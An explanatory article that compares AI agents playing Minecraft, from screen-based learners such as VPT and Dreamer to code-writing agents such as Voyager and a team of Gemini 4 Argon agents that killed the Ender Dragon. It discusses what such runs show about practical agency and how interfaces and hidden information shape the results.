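# AI agents completing video games as evidence of practical agency: Minecraft and other long games compared with operating machines

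## What a completed game can show about practical agency

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four AI agents had finished Minecraft by defeating its final boss, the Ender Dragon, with no human input during the run. Each agent ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose language model, and played by writing and running short computer programs (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026).

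Minecraft players start with nothing in a world of blocks that they can dig up, carry and build with. The game has no fixed story, but players commonly consider it finished once they kill the dragon. Faldor and colleagues cite a median time of 45 hours for human players to do this, taken from HowLongToBeat, a site that collects completion times. Since 2025, general-purpose language models have also finished other long games, including Pokémon. Faldor and colleagues generalize from their Minecraft case, arguing that complex software engineering and business tasks demand the same long-running coding and coordination. How well that inference holds depends on what the model did during the run and what people and other software did for it.

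### Practical agency and its parts

Practical agency here means the ability to carry a goal through many dependent steps with the resources available, noticing and repairing failures without human steering. This working definition leaves aside whether a model wants anything or understands what it is doing. The steps of a long-horizon task are dependent because early mistakes or losses affect what the agent can do later. A quiz of a thousand questions is long but lacks this dependence, since a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next.

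The record of a run can show several parts of this ability. An agent shows planning when it collects something before it needs it, such as food before a trip underground. It must also remember the plan, and a language model loses whatever drops out of the limited text record it works from. In *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), White, Nottingham and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on joint crafting tasks in Minecraft. Its success rate fell from 36% to 12% when they removed the summary of past events that their software updated every 15 steps.

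An agent acts when it issues actions that the environment accepts, and it checks when it compares the results with what it intended. In the transcripts of White and colleagues, one agent clearly failed to check. It tried to hand four planks to its partner and got an error indicating that the partner had never received them. It handed over its two books anyway, and then tried to craft a bookshelf, which takes three.

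After noticing a failure, an agent recovers by working out what went wrong and changing its approach. Repeating the same move until it happens to work also gets an agent past some obstacles, but it is weaker evidence of practical agency. Some agents go further and build tools. They write a program for a recurring chore, test it and reuse it.

### The loop and the harness

A language model takes in text, and often images, but produces only text, so it cannot press a key. It plays through a harness, the software that gives it observations, carries out its actions and supplies tools and memory. Play runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a description of the current situation, along with the goal and a record of earlier turns. The model replies with text that names an action. The harness carries out the action in the game and includes the result in the next description.

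A long game produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so harnesses commonly shorten the record. This step, called context compaction, can lose information, such as the coordinates of a chest, unless the agent has saved it elsewhere. Harnesses also differ in whether the game pauses while the model generates a response. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Minecraft agents, pauses the game. An ordinary Minecraft server, such as the one in the Gemini run, keeps running, so night can fall and monsters can approach before the model acts.

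### One errand, three interfaces

Consider the instruction "mine the nearest iron ore". How much of it falls to the model depends on the interface.

In screen-based play, the agent receives only the rendered image and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) uses the standard research set-up, in which the agent sees images of 640 by 360 pixels and can press keys or turn the camera by at most 10 degrees per action, so turning around takes at least 18 actions. One action in *OpenHA* (2025) moves the mouse by a few units while holding down the Control and W keys. To get the ore, the agent has to recognise its speckled texture or, if none is in view, decide where to dig. It then has to steer there without falling into lava, centre the block on the screen and hold the attack button until the block breaks. It can identify the nearest ore only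 among those it has seen. *StructAgent* (2026) runs Minecraft at 20 actions a second, so a minute of play takes 1,200 actions.

Large language models generally respond too slowly for that pace, so researchers often leave the movements to a policy, a trained network that maps observations directly to actions. In *StructAgent*, the language model GPT-4o planned, and separate specialised models served as the low-level controller. A low-level controller is the fast program or policy that turns a goal such as "walk there" into individual movements.

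Ready-made commands reduce the errand to a single line. White and colleagues gave their agents 47 of them, including one that finds the nearest block of a given type and walks to it, and another that collects a stated number of blocks. The model has to choose to collect iron and to get a stone pickaxe first, but people have already written the code that carries out those choices. White and colleagues provided the commands so that programming errors would not interfere with measuring how well agents cooperate.

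The Gemini agents used a third interface, code over structured state. Structured state is game information delivered as text or data, such as coordinates and inventory, instead of as an image of the screen. Mineflayer is an open-source JavaScript library through which a program can control a Minecraft player and read the world around it. The PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* documentation lists digging, crafting, fighting and inventory management among its functions, along with a search that finds any block in milliseconds. An add-on, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, walks the player to a stated goal across whatever terrain lies between. A model might write:

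```js
const ore = bot.findBlock({ matching: mcData.blocksByName.iron_ore.id, maxDistance: 64 })
await bot.pathfinder.goto(new GoalNear(ore.position.x, ore.position.y, ore.position.z, 2))
await bot.dig(ore)
```

The first line finds the nearest iron ore within 64 blocks, the second walks to it and the third digs it out. If there is no iron in range, the first line returns nothing and the second crashes. If the player is holding a wooden pickaxe, the block breaks and yields nothing. Deep underground, the game uses a different block type for iron, which this search misses. The model has to write code that handles these cases or revise the program after seeing the result. Writing code therefore requires more of the model than choosing a ready-made command, but much less than working from the screen.

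The first line also uses information that no human player can see. The server sends each player's software all the blocks in the surrounding region, including buried ones, and the search reads them whether or not the player could see them. Yi and colleagues tested how much this helps by keeping the models, worlds and tools the same and changing only whether the system could use blocks that the player had not seen. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs without the hidden information and in 76% to 94% with it. In a separate test of the search for iron, using one of these models, the search succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts without hidden information and in all 30 with it. When only the tools, and not the model itself, could read hidden blocks, two models still recovered 70% and 98% of the gap in score.

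An agent given hidden information still needs skill to play the game. In the same experiments, agents gathered and crafted from visible materials almost perfectly with or without it, and the smallest model gained little from knowing where the ore was because it could seldom use that information. Fights also remained hard. In a stage that began with an armed player inside a Nether fortress, hidden information raised successes only from 2 to 7 out of 30. However, a structured-state run cannot show that an agent is skilled at searching.

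Ready-made commands can change results just as much. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) had the same models play NetHack, an older dungeon game, with either single moves or 78 human-written skills such as "explore" and "fight". GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of games with single moves and 84% with the skills. Someone who saw only the second figure would credit the model with much of the programmers' work. Even with the skills, no model came close to finishing NetHack.

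Code is still a legitimate interface despite both findings. Programs can request exact data from much office software, and an agent that works well with such data has a useful skill. But a robot looking for a tool in a cluttered shed has no search function that returns the tool's location.

### What finishing Minecraft requires

The route to the dragon starts with wood, which a player can gather by hand and use to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone, and a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore. The player smelts the ore in a furnace to get ingots for an iron pickaxe, the weakest tool that can mine diamonds. Iron is common and often exposed in caves, but diamonds are rare and deep.

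The player next needs obsidian, a hard black block, and can either mine it with a diamond pickaxe or form it in place by pouring water over lava. A frame of obsidian, lit with flint and steel, becomes a portal to the Nether, a hostile second dimension. There the player has to find a fortress and kill blazes, flying monsters that drop blaze rods. The player also needs ender pearls, which come from Endermen, tall creatures that attack anyone who looks at them. Combining powder from a blaze rod with an ender pearl makes an Eye of Ender.

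Players use the eyes to find and open the portal to the End, where the dragon lives. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure that contains a portal frame with twelve sockets. The portal opens once every socket holds an eye. Ten crystals on top of obsidian pillars heal the dragon, so a player normally has to destroy them before any damage lasts.

Researchers divide this route into different numbers of steps. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) counts 24 milestones to the dragon's death, Faldor and colleagues count 13 steps, and Yi and colleagues count 22 milestones for a task that ends when the End portal opens. "Half the milestones" therefore represents different amounts of progress in different papers. The later part of the route is also much harder. In the *EviCraft* tests, which allowed one hour of game time, the three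 mid-sized models entered the Nether in only 16% to 18% of runs even with hidden information, and the strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so in 52%.

### Seeds, difficulty and death

Minecraft generates each world from a number called the seed, and in a given version of the game the same seed always produces the same world. Someone who knows the seed in advance can look up where the stronghold is and plan a route. The human record for finishing the game is 6 minutes 39 seconds in a random world and 1 minute 29 seconds in a known one. A random seed removes this advantage but makes the result depend partly on luck, since lava, food and a fortress are close together in some worlds. Yi and colleagues dealt with this by running each model five times in each of ten worlds.

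The difficulty setting also changes the task. On Peaceful, most monsters do not appear, so the player avoids much of the fighting. On Easy, monsters attack but do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger cannot kill the player.

A player who dies in ordinary survival mode drops everything it was carrying and respawns at its bed, or at the world's starting point if it has none. The dropped items vanish after about five minutes, and lava destroys them at once, but tunnels, chests and portals remain. A death can therefore undo hours of work, for example if the player burns to death while carrying rare items, but it does not end the game. The iron results in *EviCraft* suggest how much this helps. The model that found iron in only 15 of 30 isolated attempts, with ten minutes and no respawning, reached the iron pickaxe in 92% of full runs, where it had an hour and could respawn. In NetHack,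 a single mistake can end the game, and a machine that drives off a ledge does not respawn either. Some of the recovery in a Minecraft run therefore comes from the game's rules.

### Questions for each case

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* compares the Gemini result with two earlier projects in which AI agents also killed the dragon. One project paired a planner with an action-selection model and played a known seed in Peaceful mode. The other gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made tools and played on Normal difficulty. The same headline could describe all three results, and five questions help to tell such cases apart.

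*Which interface did the agent use?* The answer settles whether seeing, searching and moving were the agent's own work or came with the software.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. Turning that knowledge into working programs is still an achievement, but a different one from working out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

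People help agents most obviously by writing ready-made commands, but advice in the instructions also counts as help. Even *EviCraft*, which strictly limits what agents may see, tells them at which depths ores occur and how to dig for diamonds. Changes to the harness during a run also count, since they can amount to human steering.

A completed game is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the agent made. A set-up that wins only one time in five can still win on its first attempt, so a single success leaves the success rate very uncertain. The problem gets worse if developers publish only their best run, because ten attempts with that same set-up produce at least one win about 89% of the time.

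A model's own claim that it won a game is poor evidence that it did. A record that the game server writes automatically is better, and a scorer that the agent cannot reach is better still. Yi and colleagues send the true state of the world to their scorer through a separate channel, and the agent does not have the password for it.

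## Earlier Minecraft agents: playing from the screen and writing code

For several years, researchers tested whether Minecraft agents could obtain a diamond after starting with nothing in a random world. The MineRL Diamond competitions used this task in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and later projects kept using it as a benchmark. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions a second. The usual list of milestones has twelve items, from the first log through the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes to the diamond. Most of the route to the dragon comes after the diamond.

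Some researchers trained networks to play from the screen, so their agents had to learn to see and move. Others had a language model write programs that called the Mineflayer library, which handled most of the seeing and moving.

### Inferring the missing keystrokes

The many Minecraft videos online show what players did but not which keys they pressed, so a network cannot simply copy their actions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found a way to fill in the missing keys. They paid contractors to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement, then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each moment from a stretch of video.

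This network is given the frames after an action as well as those before it, which makes inferring the action fairly easy. If the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player has probably just pressed the inventory key. A network that plays the game has only the past frames, and it must also learn what a player would want to do next. The inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings held out for testing.

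Baker and colleagues searched for videos of ordinary survival play and found about 270,000 hours. They kept about 70,000 hours after filtering out other game modes and footage with overlays such as the player's face. The inverse dynamics model labelled this footage with actions. They then trained a second network to predict those actions from the preceding frames alone, a method called behavioural cloning. This training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs).

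The resulting network could chop trees, swim and hunt animals, but it rarely got much further. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. The team then trained it on videos of people starting new worlds, and after that with reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The agent played about 1.3 million episodes of up to ten minutes each, with a reward for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. By the end, it obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and a diamond in 15%, but they made the diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes, compared with the agent's 2.5%.

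These results took about 14 billion frames of practice, or some 22 years of continuous play. Even that much practice would not have been enough without the videos. Gathering one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and Baker and colleagues estimated that a network acting at random has a one in 2^60 chance of doing this, less than one in a quintillion. When they started reinforcement learning from an untrained network, it never learned to collect logs reliably.

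Reinforcement learning could also make the agent forget skills it had learned from the videos. While the agent is still learning to chop wood, it gets no reward for knowing how to use a furnace, so it can lose that skill before it needs it. The team countered this by penalising the agent for diverging too far from the original network. Without the penalty, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

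The trained agent could recover from some setbacks. For example, it learned to return to a crafting table it had placed earlier. But nobody could give it a new goal in words, because it chose its actions only from what it had seen so far. Early experiments with video captions made the network only weakly steerable. The agent pursued a diamond pickaxe because training had rewarded it for doing so, and a different goal would have required more training.

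### Practising inside a predictive model

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without any human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced the agent, which consists of three networks trained together. The world model compresses each observation into a code. From that code and an action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. As the agent plays, the world model learns from the agent's recorded experience, and the actor practises on short sequences that the world model generates.

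These imagined sequences last about 16 actions, or less than a second of play. Anything later reaches the actor only through the critic's estimate of future reward, in which distant rewards count for less:

R = r₀ + 0.997 r₁ + 0.997² r₂ + 0.997³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one action later, and so on. A reward one minute away is 1,200 actions away and has less than 3% of the weight of an immediate one. At the start of an episode, a diamond 20 minutes away has practically no weight.

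The intermediate rewards were therefore essential. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues gave the agent one point the first time it obtained each of the twelve items in an episode, so a new reward was usually not far off. The agent still had to discover how to get each item and how many of the earlier ones it needed, but the people who wrote the list had already picked out the objects that lead to a diamond. The agent also did not look ahead during play. The actor chose each action directly, so the agent's progress from wood to iron reflects habits formed in training more than a plan made during the run.

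Each training run took 8.9 days on a single GPU and covered 100 million actions. All ten agents found at least one diamond, which no earlier algorithm had done without human data or a specially designed sequence of training tasks. But even at the end of training, they obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Each episode lasted up to 30 minutes and ended early if the player died.

DreamerV3 also had an easier interface than a human player. Besides a small image, it received exact numbers for its inventory, health and hunger. It crafted items with single commands instead of dragging ingredients around a menu. The team followed earlier work in making blocks break faster, because an agent that acts partly at random has trouble holding a key down for long.

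### Learning from recordings alone

DreamerV3 needed about 1,400 hours of live play, which is harmless in a game but often unsafe for a half-trained robot. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, entirely on recordings. They used 2,541 hours of the contractor play that OpenAI had released with Video PreTraining, including the players' key presses and mouse movements.

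In training, the world model first learned to predict how the video would continue after a given action. The team then extended it to imitate the players on 20 named tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when each task had succeeded. Finally, the agent practised those tasks by reinforcement learning, using the world model's predictions in place of the game, and did not play the real game until the test.

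The test consisted of 1,000 one-hour episodes in random worlds. Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and used mouse and keyboard actions, including for crafting. It made a stone pickaxe in 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or seven episodes. Reaching a diamond took more than 20,000 actions and, in the successful episodes, about 21 minutes on average. Before practicing inside the world model, the same agent made an iron pickaxe in only 17% of episodes and never obtained a diamond.

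However, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of 25 subtasks during the test, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds, rather than working out the order itself. Such guidance seems to have mattered a lot. Among the versions trained only by imitation, the one that received task inputs made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes, while the one without them did so in 0.1%. The diamond result is therefore good evidence that a network can carry out a long series of movements from the screen, but weak evidence of planning.

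The world model's context covered only 9.6 seconds of video, and inventory items sometimes became unclear or changed. Even so, a person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a small wall, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft world model. The team also trained it on recordings of a robot arm, and people could then steer the simulated arm to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. That experiment tested video prediction, and no agent controlled a real robot.

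The diamond rates of these three agents do not form a ranking, because the tests differed in almost every respect:

| Agent | What it observed | How it crafted | What it learned from | Episode length | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining, after reinforcement learning | Screen image | Mouse and menus | About 70,000 hours of video, then some 22 years of live play | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
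| DreamerV3 | Small image, plus inventory and health as numbers | Single commands | About 1,400 hours of live play | Up to 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | Screen image | Mouse and menus | 2,541 hours of recordings | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also report that Dreamer 4 beat OpenAI's agent with 100 times less data. They are referring to the version that had only copied videos, not the one that also practised in the game. They also counted all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI's team found. Only 70,000 hours were left after filtering, and Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less than that.

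### Joining a language model to keyboard and mouse

Dreamer 4 could respond to 20 fixed task labels but not to ordinary sentences. Google DeepMind had already built an agent, SIMA, that followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in several games. SIMA had learned its vocabulary only from annotated gameplay and could not write text or reason in words. The SIMA Team (2025) built SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Gemini model.

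SIMA 2 receives video frames from the game, the user's instruction and its own earlier text, but no hidden data from the game. It answers with text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The agent can also use part of its output to reason or to talk to the user.

Most of the training data came from people playing games, with written instructions matched to their actions. These recordings contained no reasoning, so the team had the larger Gemini Pro add thoughts and dialogue to a small set of good examples. They mixed the gameplay with ordinary Gemini training data so the model would keep its general abilities. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

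The team also tested Gemini without the gameplay training. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and Pro in 7.0%, despite considerable effort on the instructions. General knowledge of games was evidently not enough for these models to control a character. The extra training also made the model worse at other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science questions.

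SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate in the environments it had trained on and came close to human players there. Its results in two games kept out of that training bear more directly on practical agency. In both Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points. The Minecraft test covered 50 types of fighting, gathering and crafting task. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, including collecting coal and fighting zombies, while its predecessor managed only two. These counts do not show how reliably it completed each type.

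People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. *SIMA 2* warns against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, since people more often ran out of time while the agent more often searched badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners. "Held out" means only that the games were left out of the gameplay training. Gemini had already learned about Minecraft from other data, and the team chose the game partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. ASKA is a better test of an unfamiliar game because it is newer.

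The team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100 based on the video. The agent then trained on the scored attempts. At first, it reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds it passed them all. This is a useful form of learning from failure, but the agent learned through retraining between attempts, and the scores came from a model instead of the game's own records. In a later test of progress through the game, a self-trained agent built a shelter within an hour while a person gave it step-by-step instructions.

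SIMA 2 therefore covers many games but mostly short tasks. *SIMA 2* lists very long tasks, short memory and precise control among its remaining weaknesses. The team tried to work around the first two by having Gemini Pro periodically watch the recent video, give SIMA 2 instructions and write a summary for its own next turn. Together, the two models built a campfire from a diagram, which takes several steps but far fewer than completing a game.

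### Programs in place of keystrokes

Two years before SIMA 2, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) played Minecraft through code, without seeing the screen. The agent used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write JavaScript programs that acted through Mineflayer. The researchers did not train GPT-4 further, so Voyager could store what it learned only in its saved programs and its record of past tasks.

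Each cycle began with the automatic curriculum, which chose the next task. The software sent GPT-4 a text description of the player's inventory, health, position and surroundings, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It also gave GPT-4 the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible and told it to propose a next task that was not too hard. GPT-4 might then propose making a stone shovel. A player who started in a desert could get tasks about sand and cactus before any about iron.

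GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task. The software gave it basic functions written by people, such as ones for mining a block or crafting an item. It also supplied the five most relevant programs from the skill library, Voyager's store of programs that had worked before. A program for making the shovel could therefore call an earlier one for making sticks.

Voyager then ran the program in the game and collected two kinds of feedback. The basic functions reported what had gone wrong, for instance that the player needed two more planks to make sticks. The JavaScript interpreter reported errors in the code. In one example, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe" because the player had acacia wood. After an error message showed that no such item exists, GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden axe.

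A separate call to GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested what to do. All this feedback went into the next version of the program. After a success, the software saved the program in the library under a short description and requested a new task. If four rounds did not produce a working program, it moved on to another task.

This is the kind of recovery that matters for practical agency, and the agent could reuse the corrected program in later tasks. The success check was less reliable because it depended on GPT-4's interpretation of the situation rather than a test of the game's records.

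Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made wooden and iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues judged that Voyager got about as far along Minecraft's chain of tools as DreamerV3, but noted that it did so using a scripting layer that people had built specifically for the game.

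### What the parts of Voyager contributed

When Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of Voyager, they found that the automatic curriculum was crucial to steady progress. Their comparison with other agents also suggests that the curriculum matters. Reflexion, a method in which a language model reflects on its failures, received error messages and Voyager's success check but had neither its curriculum nor its library. It did not make even a wooden tool in any of three runs. AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into smaller ones, had no library, curriculum or separate success check. It made wooden tools in all three runs but needed 92 rounds on average, compared with six for Voyager.

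Feedback on errors evidently helped little when an agent had no suitable task to work on. The comparison is rough, however, because the other methods were designed for text tasks and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft themselves.

The effect of the skill library is easier to isolate. Without it, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly as before, probably because there was little to reuse so early. Iron tools took 29 rounds on average instead of 21, and none of the three runs produced a diamond tool, compared with one of three with the library. With so few runs, the difference in diamond tools could easily be chance.

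In a second test, Voyager started in a new world with an empty inventory and was given four tasks: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a lava bucket and a compass. With its library from earlier play, it succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 and typically took 26 to 36 rounds. The library mainly saved work, since GPT-4 could evidently write most of the programs again.

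The saved programs also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library. The programs were clearly still useful after the tasks they were written for, though they all depended on the same Minecraft functions.

### What the two approaches left undone

The screen-based agents had shown that a network could learn to see, move and craft through the same controls as a person, but not that it could do so reliably with a modest amount of training. The only agent that got diamonds in a substantial share of episodes had practised for the equivalent of decades, and DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 got one in fewer than 1% of episodes. Most of the agents' skill also came from training on Minecraft itself, and people chose the intermediate goals. SIMA 2 could follow new instructions in a game it had not trained on, but only for much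 shorter tasks.

Voyager needed no gameplay training of its own and could choose its next task, but it never had to find a tree in an image or steer towards it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues chose not to compare it directly with screen-based agents, and they said they were not trying to solve perception or motor control. The way Voyager worked was also largely fixed in advance. People had decided when GPT-4 should propose a task, what feedback it should get and which programs to keep. The surrounding software limited GPT-4 to four rounds on each program, so it could not choose to try a fifth when a program almost worked.

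## Four Gemini 4 Argon agents defeat the Ender Dragon

The Gemini agents used the same Mineflayer library as Voyager but did not follow Voyager's fixed routine. Faldor and colleagues gave them a goal and general working instructions, and the agents organised the rest themselves.

### Four players and an Observer

Each of the four players was a general-purpose coding agent running Gemini 4 Argon on its own cloud machine. It had the tools it would use for software work, including a command shell, a file editor, version control and web search. It also had a persistent memory, part private and part shared with the whole team. The agents had instructions to save anything there that had to survive context compaction, such as unfinished work and next steps.

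An agent acted in the game by sending a JavaScript program to its Mineflayer player. The program ran until it finished or reached a time limit the agent had chosen, and the agent then read its text output. The harness loaded Mineflayer's pathfinding plugin but no other helpers. Programs could leave functions and values in memory for later programs to use. The agents talked through the game's chat, but an agent normally saw a message only in the output of its next program, so even an urgent warning could arrive late.

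The team played Minecraft Java Edition 1.20.4 in survival mode on Easy difficulty, in a random world without cheat commands. One paragraph of instructions about the game set the goal of killing the dragon, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the players to divide the work themselves.

The general instructions, which are the same for any environment, also required the agents to check the result of every action, try out new tools on short tasks, build their own tools when manual work was too slow or unreliable, and record lessons so that no agent met the same obstacle twice. The instructions therefore prompted the agents to keep notes and build tools, but the agents decided what to note and build.

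A fifth copy of the agent, the Observer, followed the records and published a live report. It was meant to check the players' claims, report any cheating and step in only if the environment failed. It reported no cheating and never entered the game. An observer that runs on the same model as the players might share their blind spots, but the evidence for the win doesn't depend on the Observer. The server log records one of the players earning "Free the End", the achievement Minecraft awards for killing the dragon, and none of the team's programs used a server command.

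### Thirteen hours to reach the End

The players were called janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame. Ten minutes after the first program ran, janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Within a minute auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!" The players then quickly settled into roles: gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint; bulicame dug for diamonds; janesick smelted iron and made tools; and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether.

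The team had iron tools after 14 minutes and lit the portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes. The world was kind to it here, since auratian found 55 blocks of lava, the raw material for the portal's obsidian, in a village. By the two-hour mark the team also had diamonds, the item on which researchers had tested Minecraft agents for years. But nearly all of the run was still ahead:

| Stage | Time into the run (hours:minutes) | Share of the run |
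|---|---|---|
| From the start to the Nether portal | 0:00 to 1:42 | 6% |
| Collecting pearls and blaze powder, up to the first Eyes of Ender | 1:42 to 10:43 | 33% |
| Finding and opening the End portal | 10:43 to 13:33 | 10% |
| Fighting in the End | 13:33 to 27:14 | 50% |

In the Nether, janesick found a fortress and its blaze spawner, a block that keeps producing blazes. The other three collected ender pearls in a warped forest, where Endermen are common. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is too tall, at almost three blocks, to fit under a ceiling two blocks high. The agents built low shelters, stayed inside and let the Endermen come to them. Five and a half hours into the run, they had 15 pearls in a shared chest, enough for the twelve sockets of the End portal.

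The blaze powder caused much more trouble. The team got its first blaze rods after 4 hours and 17 minutes but needed more than six hours to bring powder back to the Overworld, the world where the game starts. janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of powder. A Ghast, a flying monster that shoots fireballs, destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the attack, auratian posted a rule for the whole team, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix.

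This is better evidence of recovery than a lucky retry would be, because the agents looked for the cause and changed their procedure. But they didn't learn to divide important items among players. After losing twelve portions of powder that one player was carrying, they later let auratian carry all twelve finished eyes.

### Locating the stronghold from two throws

A thrown Eye of Ender shows the direction of the nearest stronghold but not its distance. Two throws from different places give two lines on the map, and the stronghold should lie where they cross. janesick wrote a program to find that point.

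The program threw an eye and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds for up to four and a half seconds. Height doesn't matter for this purpose, so each throw comes down to a starting point (x, z) on the map and a direction (u, w) of length one. Points on the two lines then have the form

(x₁ + t₁u₁, z₁ + t₁w₁) and (x₂ + t₂u₂, z₂ + t₂w₂),

where t₁ and t₂ are the distances travelled along each line. At the crossing, both coordinates must agree. That gives two equations with two unknowns, and solving them for t₁ gives

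t₁ = [(x₂ − x₁)w₂ − (z₂ − z₁)u₂] / (u₁w₂ − w₁u₂).

The denominator depends on the angle between the lines and is zero if they are parallel. janesick's program checked that it wasn't close to zero before dividing. In any triangulation, a small angle means that a slight error in the direction of either line moves the crossing point a long way.

The first throw started at x = 17.5, z = −164.5 and went in the direction (0.3237, −0.9461). The crossing lay 1,280.4 blocks along that line, and a block is one metre:

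x = 17.5 + 1,280.4 × 0.3237 ≈ 432

z = −164.5 − 1,280.4 × 0.9461 ≈ −1,376

The portal room was at x = 463, z = −1,406, so the estimate was off by 31 metres in one direction and 30 in the other, or about 43 metres in a straight line.

The measurement was probably much more accurate than that. Minecraft generates its worlds in chunks, squares of 16 by 16 blocks, and both coordinates of the crossing are multiples of 16. In recent versions of the game, an eye flies towards the corner of the chunk in which the stronghold begins, and the portal room can be some distance from that corner. The first line passes within a few centimetres of such a corner after more than a kilometre. Most of the 43 metres is therefore probably the distance between the stronghold's starting point and its portal room.

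This precision depended on the interface, which let the program read the eye's position to four decimal places. Experienced players know the method well, so janesick did not have to invent it. But janesick did have to write working code for it, save the data from one throw to use with the next, and act on the answer. That is a stronger example of tool use than calling a ready-made "find stronghold" command would have been.

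The agents then had to carry the eyes 1.3 kilometres from the village to the stronghold. On the way, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve, 8 metres from bulicame. Both janesick and auratian sent bulicame the exact location of the dropped eyes and the minute at which the game would delete them. bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left and, 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run, reported that the portal was open. The rescue relied on exact coordinates and a teammate who happened to be nearby, but the agents also had to understand that the eyes would be lost and how long they had to recover them.

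### Nearly fourteen hours with the dragon

The team entered the End after 13 hours and 33 minutes, and the dragon then killed its members a total of 69 times. Between attempts, the agents used Mineflayer to read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. From what they learned, they made rules that nobody should wait on the arrival platform, that they should approach the dragon only when it was perching, and that everyone should leave the End to reset the dragon if it got stuck.

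Until the dragon is dead, a player can leave the End only by dying. The agents therefore jumped into the void on purpose to respawn at their beds in the Overworld, as human players also do. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four jumped within six minutes of each other so that the game would unload the empty End and reset the dragon. This plan makes sense only where dying and trying again has almost no consequences.

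None of those rules addressed the main problem, which was that the dragon kept returning to full health. About 21 hours in, auratian pointed out that the ten crystals on the obsidian pillars were healing the dragon, and worked out that the players could reach them without a pickaxe. They could stack dirt under their feet to climb beside a pillar, punch the crystal and dig back down by hand.

The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and forty minutes, and gyldenia destroyed six of them. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal. bulicame, which had 2.5 of its 20 health points left, struck the final blow.

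Destroying the crystals is standard advice for this fight, and Gemini 4 Argon had learned a lot about Minecraft in training. Yet the agents spent about seven and a half hours in the End before they acted on this advice. The paper gives no reason for the delay, and several are plausible.

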